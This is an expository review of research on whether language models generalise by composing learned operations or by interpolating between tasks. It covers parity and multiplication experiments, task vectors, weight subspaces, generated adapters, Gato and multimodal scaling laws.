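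One study tested transformers on parity tasks in which the model had to infer the secret positions from examples. Strings of 15 bits with seven secret positions give 6,435 possible tasks. After training on about 122 of them with written steps, transformers scored more than 95% on unseen ones. In a smaller experiment without written steps, they did barely better than chance, however many tasks they had trained on. The tasks had no close neighbours to interpolate between, so the models that succeeded had learned parts they could recombine.

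The same approach worked for chains of additions and multiplications, where a few hundred training tasks were enough for about 33 million possible tasks. It also worked for translating a word through a series of languages, but the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, much faster than the theorem predicts. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over long chains.

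A model's success on new tasks can depend more on which tasks are missing from its training data than on how many. With ten bits and three secret positions in ascending order, there are 120 tasks. The researchers removed the 20 tasks whose second position was 5. The model scored 45.6% on those, no better than chance, even though it had trained on tasks with 5 as the first or third position. When they removed every task that used both 4 and 6, the model scored 96.2% on the missing tasks. It could pair positions it had never seen together, but it couldn't use a familiar position at a new step.

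### Multiplication and puzzles in 2023

Larger problems often require familiar operations at new steps. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks: multiplication, logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking any two that are next to each other. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

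To check whether the models just lacked training, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became nearly perfect on new questions of the sizes it was trained on, but failed on larger ones. Fine-tuning it on fully written-out steps led to the same failure. Continuing the training long after accuracy had levelled off didn't help either.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match parts of a calculation to parts they saw in training. The partial calculations behind correct answers had occurred more often in the training data than those behind wrong answers. This correlation doesn't prove matching, since common partial calculations may also be easier. But when the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from their fine-tuning data, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the written steps.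 Those answers probably didn't depend on the steps.

These accuracies are from models that developers have long since replaced. Malach's much smaller network multiplied four-digit numbers reliably after training on worked examples, but his test numbers had as many digits as his training numbers, so his result addresses the low accuracy but not the failure on larger problems. That failure resembles the one in the parity experiment, where the model was never trained on a position at the step where it was needed.

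### How much data a combination takes

Even when every part is familiar, a model may need to see a large share of the combinations. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) measured this share in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Suppose Ann's mother and Ben's aunt are the same person, but no text says so. If both descriptions occur with the same birthplace and the same job, a learner can infer that they are interchangeable. If it then reads where Ann's mother went to school, it can say where Ben's aunt went to school. Chang and colleagues define coverage as the set of inputs that a learner can reach from the training data through such substitutions.

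In their basic task, one lookup table turns the first two tokens of an input into a hidden result, and another turns this result and a third token into the answer. They filled both tables at random, so a model couldn't rely on any other pattern. With 50 tokens, 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every test input, if a single shared context counts as evidence that two fragments are interchangeable. But a GPT-2-style model needed about 20,000 examples, a third of the roughly 61,000 combinations of familiar parts. It learned inputs with more shared contexts sooner, and it never did better than chance on inputs outside coverage.

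For $n$ different tokens, if a learner needs $m$ shared contexts before it makes a substitution, the number of examples required grows roughly like

$$n^{2.5-0.5/m}$$

The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens required about 4.8 times as many examples. With three lookups in a row, it required about six times as many. The exponents were the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, so increasing model size did not reduce this growth. But written steps reduced the factor for three lookups to about 3.4.

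A version of the task in which the second token affected both lookups was harder still. Two pairs of tokens with the same hidden result were no longer interchangeable, because their second tokens could differ. The models failed to generalise fully even when trained on most of the possible combinations, and writing out the steps solved only part of the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that language models may struggle with planning for a similar reason, because one choice can affect the outcome in several ways.

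Natural tasks have more structure than random tables. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can also use general properties of an operation, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, or reuse one operation at several steps. In Abedsoltan and colleagues' parity chains, every step applies the same operation, exclusive or, to a different bit, which may be why so few training tasks were enough.

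### A store of programs

Chollet explains many of these failures by describing a language model as a store of small programs. A prompt retrieves a program and supplies its input. Because the network represents programs as points in a continuous space, a prompt can also retrieve a blend of two programs. In Chollet's view, this allows only local generalisation, meaning that the model can handle variations on what it has stored but not a task that needs a new program.

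Running "sort these letters" and then "move each letter one place along the alphabet" gives a well-defined new function, but a blend of the two programs has no clear meaning. A store that can only blend its programs would therefore cover few of the 8.25 trillion combinations.

One objection is that in-context learning is itself learning. Raventós and colleagues' transformers worked out regression coefficients that were in none of their training tasks, so they got from the prompt a function they hadn't stored. Chollet could answer that they had stored one program, regression, and that the examples in the prompt were its input. But the same answer would apply to a stored program for following instructions, which could take any other program as its input. The disagreement is then about how general the stored programs are, and being limited to stored programs no longer implies a narrow range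 of tasks.

Another objection is that a model that writes out its reasoning can search for a new program by trying a step, checking the result and trying something else. Written steps do make the search much smaller. In the parity experiment with seven secret positions, they replace one choice among 6,435 tasks with seven choices among at most 15 positions. But the examples in those prompts already included the result of each step, so the model never had to discover the steps. When the examples give only final answers, the model has no partial success to build on, as in the star-graph puzzle. Written reasoning can therefore take a model beyond its stored programs when it can check its progress, but it helps much less when only a complete solution can be checked.

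### Telling composition from interpolation

A task that looks new can be equivalent to a familiar one. For example, sorting the letters of a word and then picking the most common one gives the same answer as picking it without sorting. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, showed how much this can distort a test. They trained small transformers on sequences of string operations, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, and tested them on sequences not used in training.

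The researchers compared the sequences on 1,000 random inputs and formed groups by linking any two that gave the same output at least 1% of the time. Models that gave only the final answer scored 70% when every test sequence belonged to a group that also appeared in training, but 4% when none did. When the researchers linked only sequences that agreed at least 95% of the time, the models scored 84% on groups absent from training, because many of the test sequences still overlapped with the training data.

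In a cleaner test, Pruthi and colleagues used random lookup tables as the operations, so that no two sequences had the same overall effect. Models that gave only the final answer scored zero on new sequences, even those with two operations, while models that wrote down each intermediate result were nearly perfect. The latter had combined known operations into functions that matched nothing in their training data, which interpolation between whole tasks can't explain. But they did worse when the test used operations at steps where they had rarely occurred in training.

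The researchers also fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open language model, to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that computed the same functions as the test programs, but only slightly when it didn't. Pruthi and colleagues caution that this overlap may not explain the whole gain, because real programs differ in many other ways.

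Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring a language model's accuracy on each operation alone, then testing it on sequences whose overall effect matches no training task. If the model composes operations, and its errors at different steps are independent, its accuracy on a sequence should be close to the product of its accuracies on the individual operations. For five operations at 99% each, that is about 95%, regardless of how similar the new task is to the training tasks. If the model interpolates between whole tasks, its accuracy should fall as the nearest training task gets less similar, even if it performs each operation perfectly on its own.

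Nobody can search trillions of tokens for every text that has the same effect as a test sequence. Researchers would therefore have to invent the operations, like the secret token values in the OLMo experiment, and teach them separately. They would also need to compare answers with and without written steps, since Pruthi and colleagues' small transformers passed only when they wrote the steps down.

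## Whether trained models contain a shared map of tasks

Researchers can also look inside a language model to find out whether it interpolates between tasks. If pretraining produces a dense map of tasks, each task should have a position in the model, similar tasks should be close together, and the positions in between should also correspond to tasks the model can do. Researchers have looked for such positions in the activations (the vectors a transformer computes while reading a prompt) and in the weights.

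### Copying a task from one prompt to another

Suppose a prompt lists several words with their opposites and ends with a new word and "A:". The vector at that last colon must carry much of what the later layers need to answer. Hendel and others (2023) copied this vector, which they called a task vector, from a middle layer. They gave the model a different word without any examples and replaced the vector at the last colon in the same layer with the copy. The model produced the opposite of the different word. Todd and others (2024) found a similar "function vector", which combines the effects of several attention heads and is added to the activations instead of replacing them.

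In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested task vectors on 14 simple tasks, using three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3. They took each vector from a prompt that ended in a randomly chosen question, so that it would carry the task and not the answer. On 12 of the tasks, vectors taken after more examples worked better, roughly in line with the model's own improvement. The other two tasks were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a short list. The models got much better at these with more examples, but even after 32, the vector recovered less than half of the models' accuracy.

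On most tasks, vectors copied from other punctuation marks and labels in the prompt had almost no effect. Yet a linear classifier could use those vectors to identify almost perfectly which of the 14 tasks the prompt contained. A vector can therefore contain enough information to identify a task without being enough to make the model do it. As with the readouts from the orbit models, a neat arrangement of tasks isn't evidence that the model uses it.

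When a prompt asked for several tasks in a row, the vector at the colon restored only the ability to do the first. Information about the later tasks appeared at the commas between answers, but inserting the comma vectors alone didn't fully restore the ability to do them. The vector for finding opposites also differed slightly when that task came first in a chain. Li and colleagues changed only one token and one layer at a time in most tests, so they may have missed information spread more widely. Still, their results don't fit a simple map with one fixed point for each task.

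The vectors for different tasks formed separate clusters. Either a shared map or a list of labels that each select a stored procedure would produce such clusters. Fourteen tasks are also too few to show whether the space between the clusters contains anything useful.

*Beyond Language* (2026) tested whether shared structure extends beyond the examples used to find it. It used nine of its 18 concepts to find a small set of directions that represent a concept in the same way across different formats. A classifier then identified the other nine from their positions along these directions with 29 to 43% accuracy, compared with 5.6% by chance. Random directions would be a harder comparison than chance, because they also preserve some differences between concepts. The test involved concepts rather than whole tasks, but a map of tasks would need to pass a similar test.

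### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

The second place to look is the weights. Fine-tuning normally adjusts all of them, but one can restrict it to a few directions:

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the list of pretrained weights, $z$ is a short list of $d$ numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random matrix that turns those numbers into a change in all the weights. Training adjusts only $z$. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ for which this works nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

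Aghajanyan and others (2020) found that a surprisingly small $d$ is often enough. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 parameters. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold 208 bits, as much as 26 characters of plain text. That is far too little to encode a method for solving mathematical problems, so nearly all of the method must already have been in the model.

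A low intrinsic dimension suggests that a very large set of weight settings can do the task. Similarly, a line in a random direction through a room will hit a wall but almost certainly miss a thin wire. One free number, the position along the line, is enough to reach the wall because the wall has only one dimension fewer than the room. The intrinsic dimension is not the dimension of a task manifold, and it doesn't show how the task is related to any other.

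A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't mean that the model can already do the task. Someone still has to find the right values of $z$, which takes examples or a way to score answers. The dimension can't be low for every task. Adding 10,000 random phone numbers of 20 bits each to a model takes 200,000 bits, or at least 12,500 16-bit parameters. The low dimensions come from tasks that pretraining had largely prepared the model for.

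### Putting many tasks in one space

To find a map, researchers have to put many tasks in the same space. *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning* (2021) did this with soft prompts. The researchers tuned a separate soft prompt for each training task and learned to compress all the prompts into short lists of numbers. They then kept the decompression step fixed and tuned only a short list for each new task. If this works on tasks that weren't used to learn the compression, the tasks share some structure.

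Without such a test, a low dimension can be an artefact. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) found an eight-dimensional space containing eight fine-tuned models, one for each task, but any eight points fit into eight dimensions, whether or not they have anything in common. The tasks also had low similarity within that space, which suggests that each mostly had its own directions.

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, looked at far more models. Many of these were adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights that leave the original weights unchanged. The usual kind, called LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

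$$W+B^{\top}A$$

where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices than $W$ and are the only parts trained. The researchers collected 500 adapters for one language model, Mistral-7B, each trained on a different written task. For each layer, they combined the matching matrices from all the adapters, subtracted the average, and looked for the directions that accounted for most of the remaining variation. In every layer, 16 directions or fewer were enough to capture most of it.

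They then rebuilt adapters using only the shared directions. The rebuilt adapters worked well, even for tasks not used to find the directions, while adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did much worse. They also tested five image classifiers from outside a collection of about 500. These classifiers averaged 87.8% accuracy when rebuilt from 16 shared directions per layer, down from 91.3%.

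Learning a new task is a harder test than rebuilding a finished model, so Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on new tasks while keeping the shared directions fixed. On six language tests, each with directions taken from the other five, the language model RoBERTa averaged 84.0, compared with 83.7 for ordinary adapters. An image classifier trained this way had about 10,000 adjustable parameters instead of 86 million. It scored 90.1% on a set of 100 everyday categories, compared with 92.8% for full training. On pictures of flowers, it scored 90.1% instead of 98.8%, which is about eight times as many errors. The shared directions therefore left out much of what that task needed.

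The 16 directions describe the rows or columns of each weight matrix, so they don't give a 16-dimensional map of tasks. If a matrix has 1,000 columns and each is a different mix of the same 16 directions, a task still needs 16,000 numbers for that matrix alone. Using 16 shared directions for both rows and columns reduces this to 256, but a model has many matrices. The shared space also includes every mix of its directions, and there is no guarantee that most of these mixes do anything useful.

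### What the choice of tasks can hide

The 500 tasks may be less varied than they seem. The task list in *Compress then Serve* (2024) includes translation from Bengali to English, English to Bengali, and Tamil to Bengali. Holding out one of these while keeping the others is an easy test.

Suppose 500 tasks come in 15 kinds, and adapters for the same kind of task are almost identical. The adapters, as points, would form 15 tight clusters, and 14 directions would capture nearly all the differences between them, because 15 points never span more than 14 dimensions. The low dimension would reflect how many kinds of task the researchers had collected. To find out whether tasks in general have a low dimension, they would have to keep adding new kinds and see whether the number of directions stops growing.

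The shared directions may also come from the network rather than the tasks, since all 500 adapters modify the same pretrained model. Kaushik and colleagues partly addressed this with nine image classifiers trained separately from scratch. On tasks left out of the analysis, models rebuilt from shared directions averaged 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the originals. This rules out a common pretrained model as the only explanation. But all nine classifiers had the same architecture, and Kaushik and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter more than other factors.

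Their mathematical analysis shows how accurately one could estimate a shared space from a sample of tasks if such a space exists. They state that the analysis doesn't prove the space is universal. *Position* (2026), which argues for developing models that generate weights, calls the evidence for shared subspaces preliminary. It also lists "the absence of smooth locality" among the difficulties of working with weights, which is a problem for finding a smooth map in them.

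### Adapters written from a description

If there is a usable map, we should be able to find a new task's position from its description, without training on the task. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) tried this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. In *Text-to-LoRA* (2025), Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues built a hypernetwork that produces a LoRA adapter for a large language model from a description in ordinary language.

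The researchers trained the hypernetwork on 479 tasks from the same collection as the Mistral adapters, with 128 descriptions of each task. For each training example, the hypernetwork produced an adapter, Mistral-7B used it to attempt the task, and the researchers adjusted the hypernetwork to reduce the resulting error. They tested it on benchmarks that were not among the training tasks, after removing ten training datasets that overlapped with the benchmarks. The table shows the average over eight of these benchmarks.

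| Mistral-7B with | Average score |
|---|---|
| No addition | 60.0 |
| The task description in the prompt | 65.8 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 66.5 |
| One adapter trained on all the training tasks | 71.9 |
| An adapter generated from the description | 73.9 |
| A separate adapter trained on each benchmark | 75.8 |

The generated adapters improved the average by 13.9 points, but a single adapter shared across all the benchmarks added 11.9. Only the remaining two points are evidence that the hypernetwork found something specific to each task. The generated adapters did slightly worse than the shared one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, they scored 66.5%, while an adapter trained on that test scored 92.6%.

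Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, as are many of the training tasks. A test of writing short programs gives better evidence of wider generalisation, because the training tasks included no code generation. The generated adapters scored 51.9% on it, compared with 48.1% for the shared adapter and 43.1% for the unmodified model, Mistral-7B. But Mistral-7B could already program to some extent, so the hypernetwork didn't have to supply that skill.

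In another experiment, the researchers trained the same hypernetwork to copy existing adapters from their descriptions, instead of training it on the tasks themselves. It reproduced adapters it had been trained on, but failed on unseen tasks. They point out that two related tasks may need the same ability but end up with very different adapters, because separate training runs can find different solutions. If so, similar tasks don't necessarily have similar adapters, and a network can't produce adapters for unseen tasks by interpolating between those it has learned.

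When trained on the tasks themselves, the hypernetwork did produce adapters that formed meaningful clusters, and it improved with more training tasks. It learned this partial map through post-training on hundreds of labelled datasets. Next-token pretraining had not produced a ready-made map from descriptions to adapters. Later systems use the same technique for other purposes. For example, *vSFT* (2026) uses it to update an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's comments.

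### Searching around the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola asked how many good models lie close to a pretrained one. They added a small random number to every weight and measured how often the changed model did better on a task by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m)=P\big(s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big)$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $\epsilon$ is the random change. They call $\delta(m)$ the solution density. In the Qwen2.5 family of open models, it rose with model size. On GSM8K, none of the 500 random changes to the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) left its score at least as high as before, while 64% did for the model with 32 billion parameters. The 64% figure uses a margin of zero, so harmless changes that move the score up or down at random would give about 50%. But the density also rose with model size when only gains of several percentage points were counted.

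The random changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. Gan and Isola measured this on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that the specialisation grew with model size. They describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of task experts. To use these experts, they made up to 5,000 randomly changed models, scored each on 200 examples, and answered new questions by a vote among the best 50. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of training compute, though the comparison favoured the voting method because the other models usually gave only one answer each.

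Some of the improvement was superficial. On GSM8K, voting among variants of a three-billion-parameter model gave 86.7% accuracy. Of this, 19 percentage points came from problems the original model had got right but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained networks to continue curves. When they randomly changed the weights of a network trained on several kinds of curve, the changed versions produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a test line well. A network trained only on lines already continued the line almost perfectly, and changing its weights made little difference. Variety in pretraining therefore seems to matter, as it did in the experiments on task diversity, but Gan and Isola leave open whether it also explains the results for language models.

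In an October 2026 reply, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues questioned whether the experts exist. They reproduced the gains, then got similar ones without changing any weights. They gave each variant of the model a random preference for some tokens over others and kept it the same for every question and every step of an answer. They then selected the best 50 variants and let them vote as before. They also took a vote among ordinary random samples from the unmodified model, with no selection.

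The table gives their results for a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. Countdown problems require combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and MATH-500 contains competition math problems.

| Method, % correct | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 66.6 | 87.5 | 63.3 |
| Random weight changes, selection and vote | 91.7 | 89.8 | 80.7 |
| Random token preferences, selection and vote | 90.7 | 91.9 | 81.3 |
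| Ordinary sampling and vote | 92.1 | 89.4 | 77.7 |

A random preference for certain tokens is not an arithmetic skill, so the similar scores suggest that much of the gain comes from producing varied answers and voting, although selection helped weaker models more. In a fuller comparison under the original conditions, Dufour and colleagues found no significant difference between random weight changes and random token preferences in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method was significantly better in three of the other six.

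They don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, and their language experiments stopped at seven billion parameters, whereas Gan and Isola found the highest density at 32 billion. But the success of the voting method is no longer good evidence for such structure. "Dense" refers to how often a random change helps on one of seven chosen tasks, so even if the experts exist, the neighbourhood may not contain experts for most other tasks.

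Picking the best of 5,000 models supplies only about 12 bits of information, so nearly everything the winner can do must come from pretraining. This supports the idea that large models contain abilities they don't show by default. But the search needs scored examples, so a user with a new task and no way to score the answers couldn't use it to find those abilities.

### What would show a map, and what would refute one

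Researchers testing whether tasks lie on a shared low-dimensional manifold should choose tasks by a rule instead of relying on popular benchmarks. They could invent many families of tasks, train a model on some tasks from each, and count the directions needed to describe the differences between tasks as they add families. If the tasks do lie on such a manifold, the count should level off. If the count keeps rising in proportion to the number of families, each family has its own directions, and the model has something closer to a list of tasks than a shared map.

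They would also need to leave some task families out of both the model's training and the construction of the map. They should then be able to predict the position of a left-out task from its description alone, set the model to that position and get correct answers without further training. The generated adapters come closest to this test, but Mistral-7B's pretraining data may have included similar tasks.

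The positions between tasks also need testing. If one vector makes a model write formally and another makes it write casually, moving from the first to the second in ten small steps should change the style steadily. A steady change would be evidence that a language model has a smooth surface like the one a small transformer learned for rectangles. Translation into French and translation into Tamil have no useful midpoint, so a failure between them would be evidence against a single surface but not against separate patches.

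A shared map would be in serious doubt if closely related tasks had unrelated positions, or if the model became useless between tasks that have a sensible midpoint. The hypernetwork that copied adapters may have failed because related tasks had unrelated positions. But separately trained networks can do the same task with very different weights, so a single model's activations could still form a map even if the adapters don't. The two counting tasks would be a good place to start testing activations. The models learned these tasks from examples, but no single vector that Li and colleagues copied into a new prompt could fully reproduce them, so a map made of such vectors would leave them out.

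## Images, robots and tasks that leave no text

A robot that folds laundry has to turn camera images into movements, and few people have written down how to do that. Premise 1 is that such a task can still be written as a sequence, and premise 6 is that enough recordings of such tasks exist. Pictures, speech and robotics are harder tests of both premises than text is.

### Tokens for pictures, speech and movement

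Before a transformer can predict a picture token by token, another network has to turn the picture into tokens. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, used a network that describes each small region with a vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed list of 8,192 vectors. A 256-by-256-pixel picture becomes 1,024 tokens, which a decoder can turn back into a picture. For speech, they used a list of 2,000 entries and represented each second with 50 tokens.

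The tokens leave out detail. Each picture token carries 13 bits, so the whole picture takes up 1,664 bytes, compared with 196,608 for the raw pixels. The researchers chose a tokeniser trained to preserve faces and prominent objects especially well, but it might lose a serial number in small print. If it does, a model that receives only the tokens can't read the number, however large the model is. Premise 1 therefore holds for a task only if the tokeniser keeps the details the task depends on.

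Movements are simpler to convert. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind model that controls robots, plays games and writes text. Each command to a joint is a number between −1 and 1. The researchers divided this range into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 0, and added 32,000 to each bin number to get its token, because text tokens already used the lower numbers. A command of 0.5 falls into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. A recording of a robot at work then becomes one long sequence of tokens for what the robot observed and did at each moment.

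Some systems of this kind predict only part of the string. Gato's training loss counts only text and actions, so the model never learns to predict the next camera image. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used next-token prediction for text but trained the same model to produce pictures by gradually removing noise. The success of such systems is evidence that one network can learn from many kinds of recording, which is a broader claim than one about next-token prediction.

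Robots also have to act on time. The robot arm in Gato's tests needed a new command every 0.05 seconds, so Reed and colleagues kept the model small and gave it a much shorter context when it controlled the arm. A transformer can compute much more when it writes out intermediate steps, but a robot catching a falling cup has no time to write thousands of tokens.

### One network for 604 tasks

DeepMind trained Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks. All but eight are control tasks, such as playing Atari video games, making simulated bodies walk, exploring 3D mazes and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Control tasks made up 85% of the training sequences, and text and captioned pictures made up the rest.

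The control recordings came mostly from other programs that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning, usually one program per task. Reed and colleagues kept the attempts that earned at least 80% of the expert program's score. Because different tasks can look alike, a quarter of the training sequences began with an excerpt from another recording of the same task. In the tests, a demonstration in the prompt also showed Gato which task to do.

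The researchers scored Gato on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert program's performance. It scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 of the 51 standard Atari games. With the real robot arm, it succeeded in 50.2% of its attempts to stack blocks of shapes it had never handled, about the same as the 49% achieved by a system trained only for stacking.

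Reed and colleagues then tested Gato on four tasks that they had left out of training. They wanted to teach these tasks through the prompt, but Gato's context holds only 1,024 tokens, and one camera image can take more than a hundred. Early attempts at in-context learning brought no significant improvement, so they fine-tuned a smaller version, with 364 million parameters, on up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task. They compared versions with different pretraining, including one with no pretraining.

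| New task | After pretraining on everything | After pretraining on text and pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Best result, by a small margin | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples in the right order in a 3D maze | No better than after pretraining on similar mazes alone | Better than no pretraining |
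| Atari boxing | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

The researchers suggest that pictures helped with the maze because the maze's images look fairly natural, and that nothing helped with boxing because the game looks very unlike the other data.

Gato did much better at a new task for the real robot arm, stacking a blue block on a green one. All the stacking data in its pretraining showed a red block going onto a blue one, which takes nearly the same movements. The researchers recorded 500 human demonstrations of the new task, added some simulated ones, and fine-tuned Gato on them. It then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

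### The dispute over Gato

Readers disagreed about what Gato had shown. In a forum thread named after the paper, *A Generalist Agent*, one commenter concluded that anyone who can build specialised agents for thousands of tasks can now easily combine them in one model. Others were struck that learning so many tasks together hadn't ruined performance on any of them, since networks had often lost one skill while learning another.

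Sceptics answered that Gato had merely compressed hundreds of existing programs into one network. A folder of those programs, with a script to open the right one, would do the same job, they argued, often with higher scores. For a new task, an engineer could fine-tune the most related program instead of paying to train Gato. Defenders pointed out that the original programs may be lost or too slow to use, and that recordings can also come from people. In the forum thread, one sceptic predicted that a larger Gato would keep improving, but that most of its intelligence would come from the demonstrations.

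Reed and colleagues also trained a network of Gato's size only on Atari. It matched or beat the average human on 44 games, compared with Gato's 23, so their results don't support the claim that the tasks can share a network without hurting performance. Gato had spent only about a tenth of its training on Atari, which may explain part of the gap, but training on hundreds of other tasks didn't close it.

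The sceptics have the stronger case on transfer. Broad pretraining clearly helped with only one or two of the four new tasks, and the success with the blue block drew on a closely related task. But Gato was small even in 2022, and a larger network may learn more of what its tasks have in common. Gato's scores also don't show the limit of what today's robots can do. A demanding test of a general robot would put it in an unfamiliar building, give it a task it had never practised, or move the same model to a different body. Reed and colleagues hoped that a generalist model could adapt to new bodies from little data, but their tests on real robots all used one kind of arm.

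### When modalities compete

The Gato researchers compared transfer at only one model size, so their tests can't show whether more scale would produce more transfer. Aghajanyan and colleagues studied that question directly, though they measured loss instead of success at tasks. They trained models with 8 million to 30 billion parameters on seven kinds of data, or modalities, including speech, pictures, code and molecules written as strings of symbols. Two modalities compete if one model trained on both does worse than two separate models, each trained on the same amount of one modality. They have synergy if the joint model does better.

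The researchers extended the usual scaling law to pairs of modalities. Let $L_i$ and $L_j$ be the losses that separate models of the same size would reach. The loss of the joint model is then

$$L_{ij}=\frac{L_i+L_j}{2}-C+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the total number of tokens from both modalities. The constant $C$ is the most that the two modalities can help each other, because of what they have in common. The last two terms are the cost of learning both at once, which shrinks as the model and the data grow.

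Suppose $C$ is 0.1, and the penalties are 0.12 for model size and 0.03 for data. The joint model's loss is then 0.05 higher than the separate models' average loss. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, making the model ten times larger halves the model-size penalty to 0.06. The penalties now add up to 0.09, which is less than $C$, so the joint model's loss is 0.01 lower than the average.

For speech and text, the law predicted that competition would turn into synergy at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on slightly more data and found synergy, as predicted. This is good evidence that scale can turn competition into synergy, but it comes from one pair of modalities and one large model. The law also implies that unrelated modalities, with a $C$ of zero, would not help each other at any scale.

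Newer measurements show that the effect can differ by direction. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments with text, pictures and audio, all turned into tokens. They estimated how much the other modalities change the value of a modality's own data. Without repeated data, the effective number of tokens for modality $m$ is

$$D_m\,e^{\sum_k v_{k\to m}h_k}$$

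where $h_k$ is the share of the training data from another modality $k$, and $v_{k\to m}$ is negative if $k$ interferes with $m$. From pictures to text, $v$ was −0.558. If a developer adds 100 billion picture tokens to a trillion text tokens, pictures make up 9.1% of the data, and the text is worth about 5% less. Pictures interfered even more with audio, at −0.795, while audio had no reliable effect on text or pictures.

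Text helped the models predict captions from pictures but made them worse at predicting pictures from captions. A single number for "text and vision" therefore obscures this difference. Khandelwal and colleagues warn that their numbers depend on the tokenisers and network design, and shouldn't be treated as universal.

Some of the harm that pictures seem to do to text prediction may come from their captions. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus an equal amount of visual data. Adding video without captions slightly improved the prediction of ordinary web text, while adding captioned pictures made it worse. The researchers suggest that captions shift the kind of text the model learns to predict. Khandelwal and colleagues used captioned pictures as their visual data, so this could explain part of their result. But Tong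 and colleagues also gave text and pictures separate feed-forward networks, which makes interference between the two less likely.

### What pictures add to language

If pictures and text share one map of tasks, learning from pictures should improve some tasks stated entirely in words. To isolate this effect, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of models on the same documents in the same order. One model in each pair received the pictures, and the other received blank padding in their place. Both predicted only the text.

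The pictures made almost no difference to the loss on pure text, which stayed within about 0.13% across all comparisons. The average over 15 language benchmarks barely changed either. On text that accompanied pictures, the models with real pictures did better, and ten times the computing power multiplied their advantage by about 1.8.

Wu and colleagues also tested spatial reasoning with text-only prompts. In the largest pair of models, the one trained with pictures was fairly steadily better at locating objects, navigating and planning sequences of moves. Its advantage was less consistent in geometry and in common sense about physical objects, though one would expect physical common sense to be among the first to benefit. Training with pictures can therefore improve performance on purely verbal tasks, but only on some of them. The researchers note that their analysis doesn't establish whether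 repeated training runs would give the same results.

When a model first trains on pictures may matter too. According to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), most models that handle pictures join a finished language model to a separately trained image network through a small connecting layer. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that models did better on language tests when they trained on pictures from the start than when pictures were added after 60% of training.

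### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A small connecting layer could hardly join two networks unless they already represented the world in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and others proposed a more general version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. The proposed reason is that pictures and text both come from the same world, so accurate models of either should arrive at a similar description of it.

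One way to test the claim is to compare neighbours. Take 1,000 photographs with captions. For each photograph, list the ten others whose vectors are closest in the image model. Then list the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, and count how many items are on both lists. If $S_i$ and $T_i$ are the two lists for item $i$, each with $k$ entries, the score over $n$ items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_i\cap T_i|}{k}$$

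Identical lists of neighbours score 1, and unrelated lists score about 0.01. Huh and others found that better language models agreed more with image models, but the highest score was about 0.16, and they left open how to interpret it.

The method has weaknesses. Some other measures of similarity rise because larger models use longer vectors, so a fair test has to compare each score with the score for shuffled pairs. A more basic problem is that captions mention only what people chose to put into words, so the test favours the part of a picture that language already covers. Two models can both represent a cup as similar to a mug without representing how hard to grip either one.

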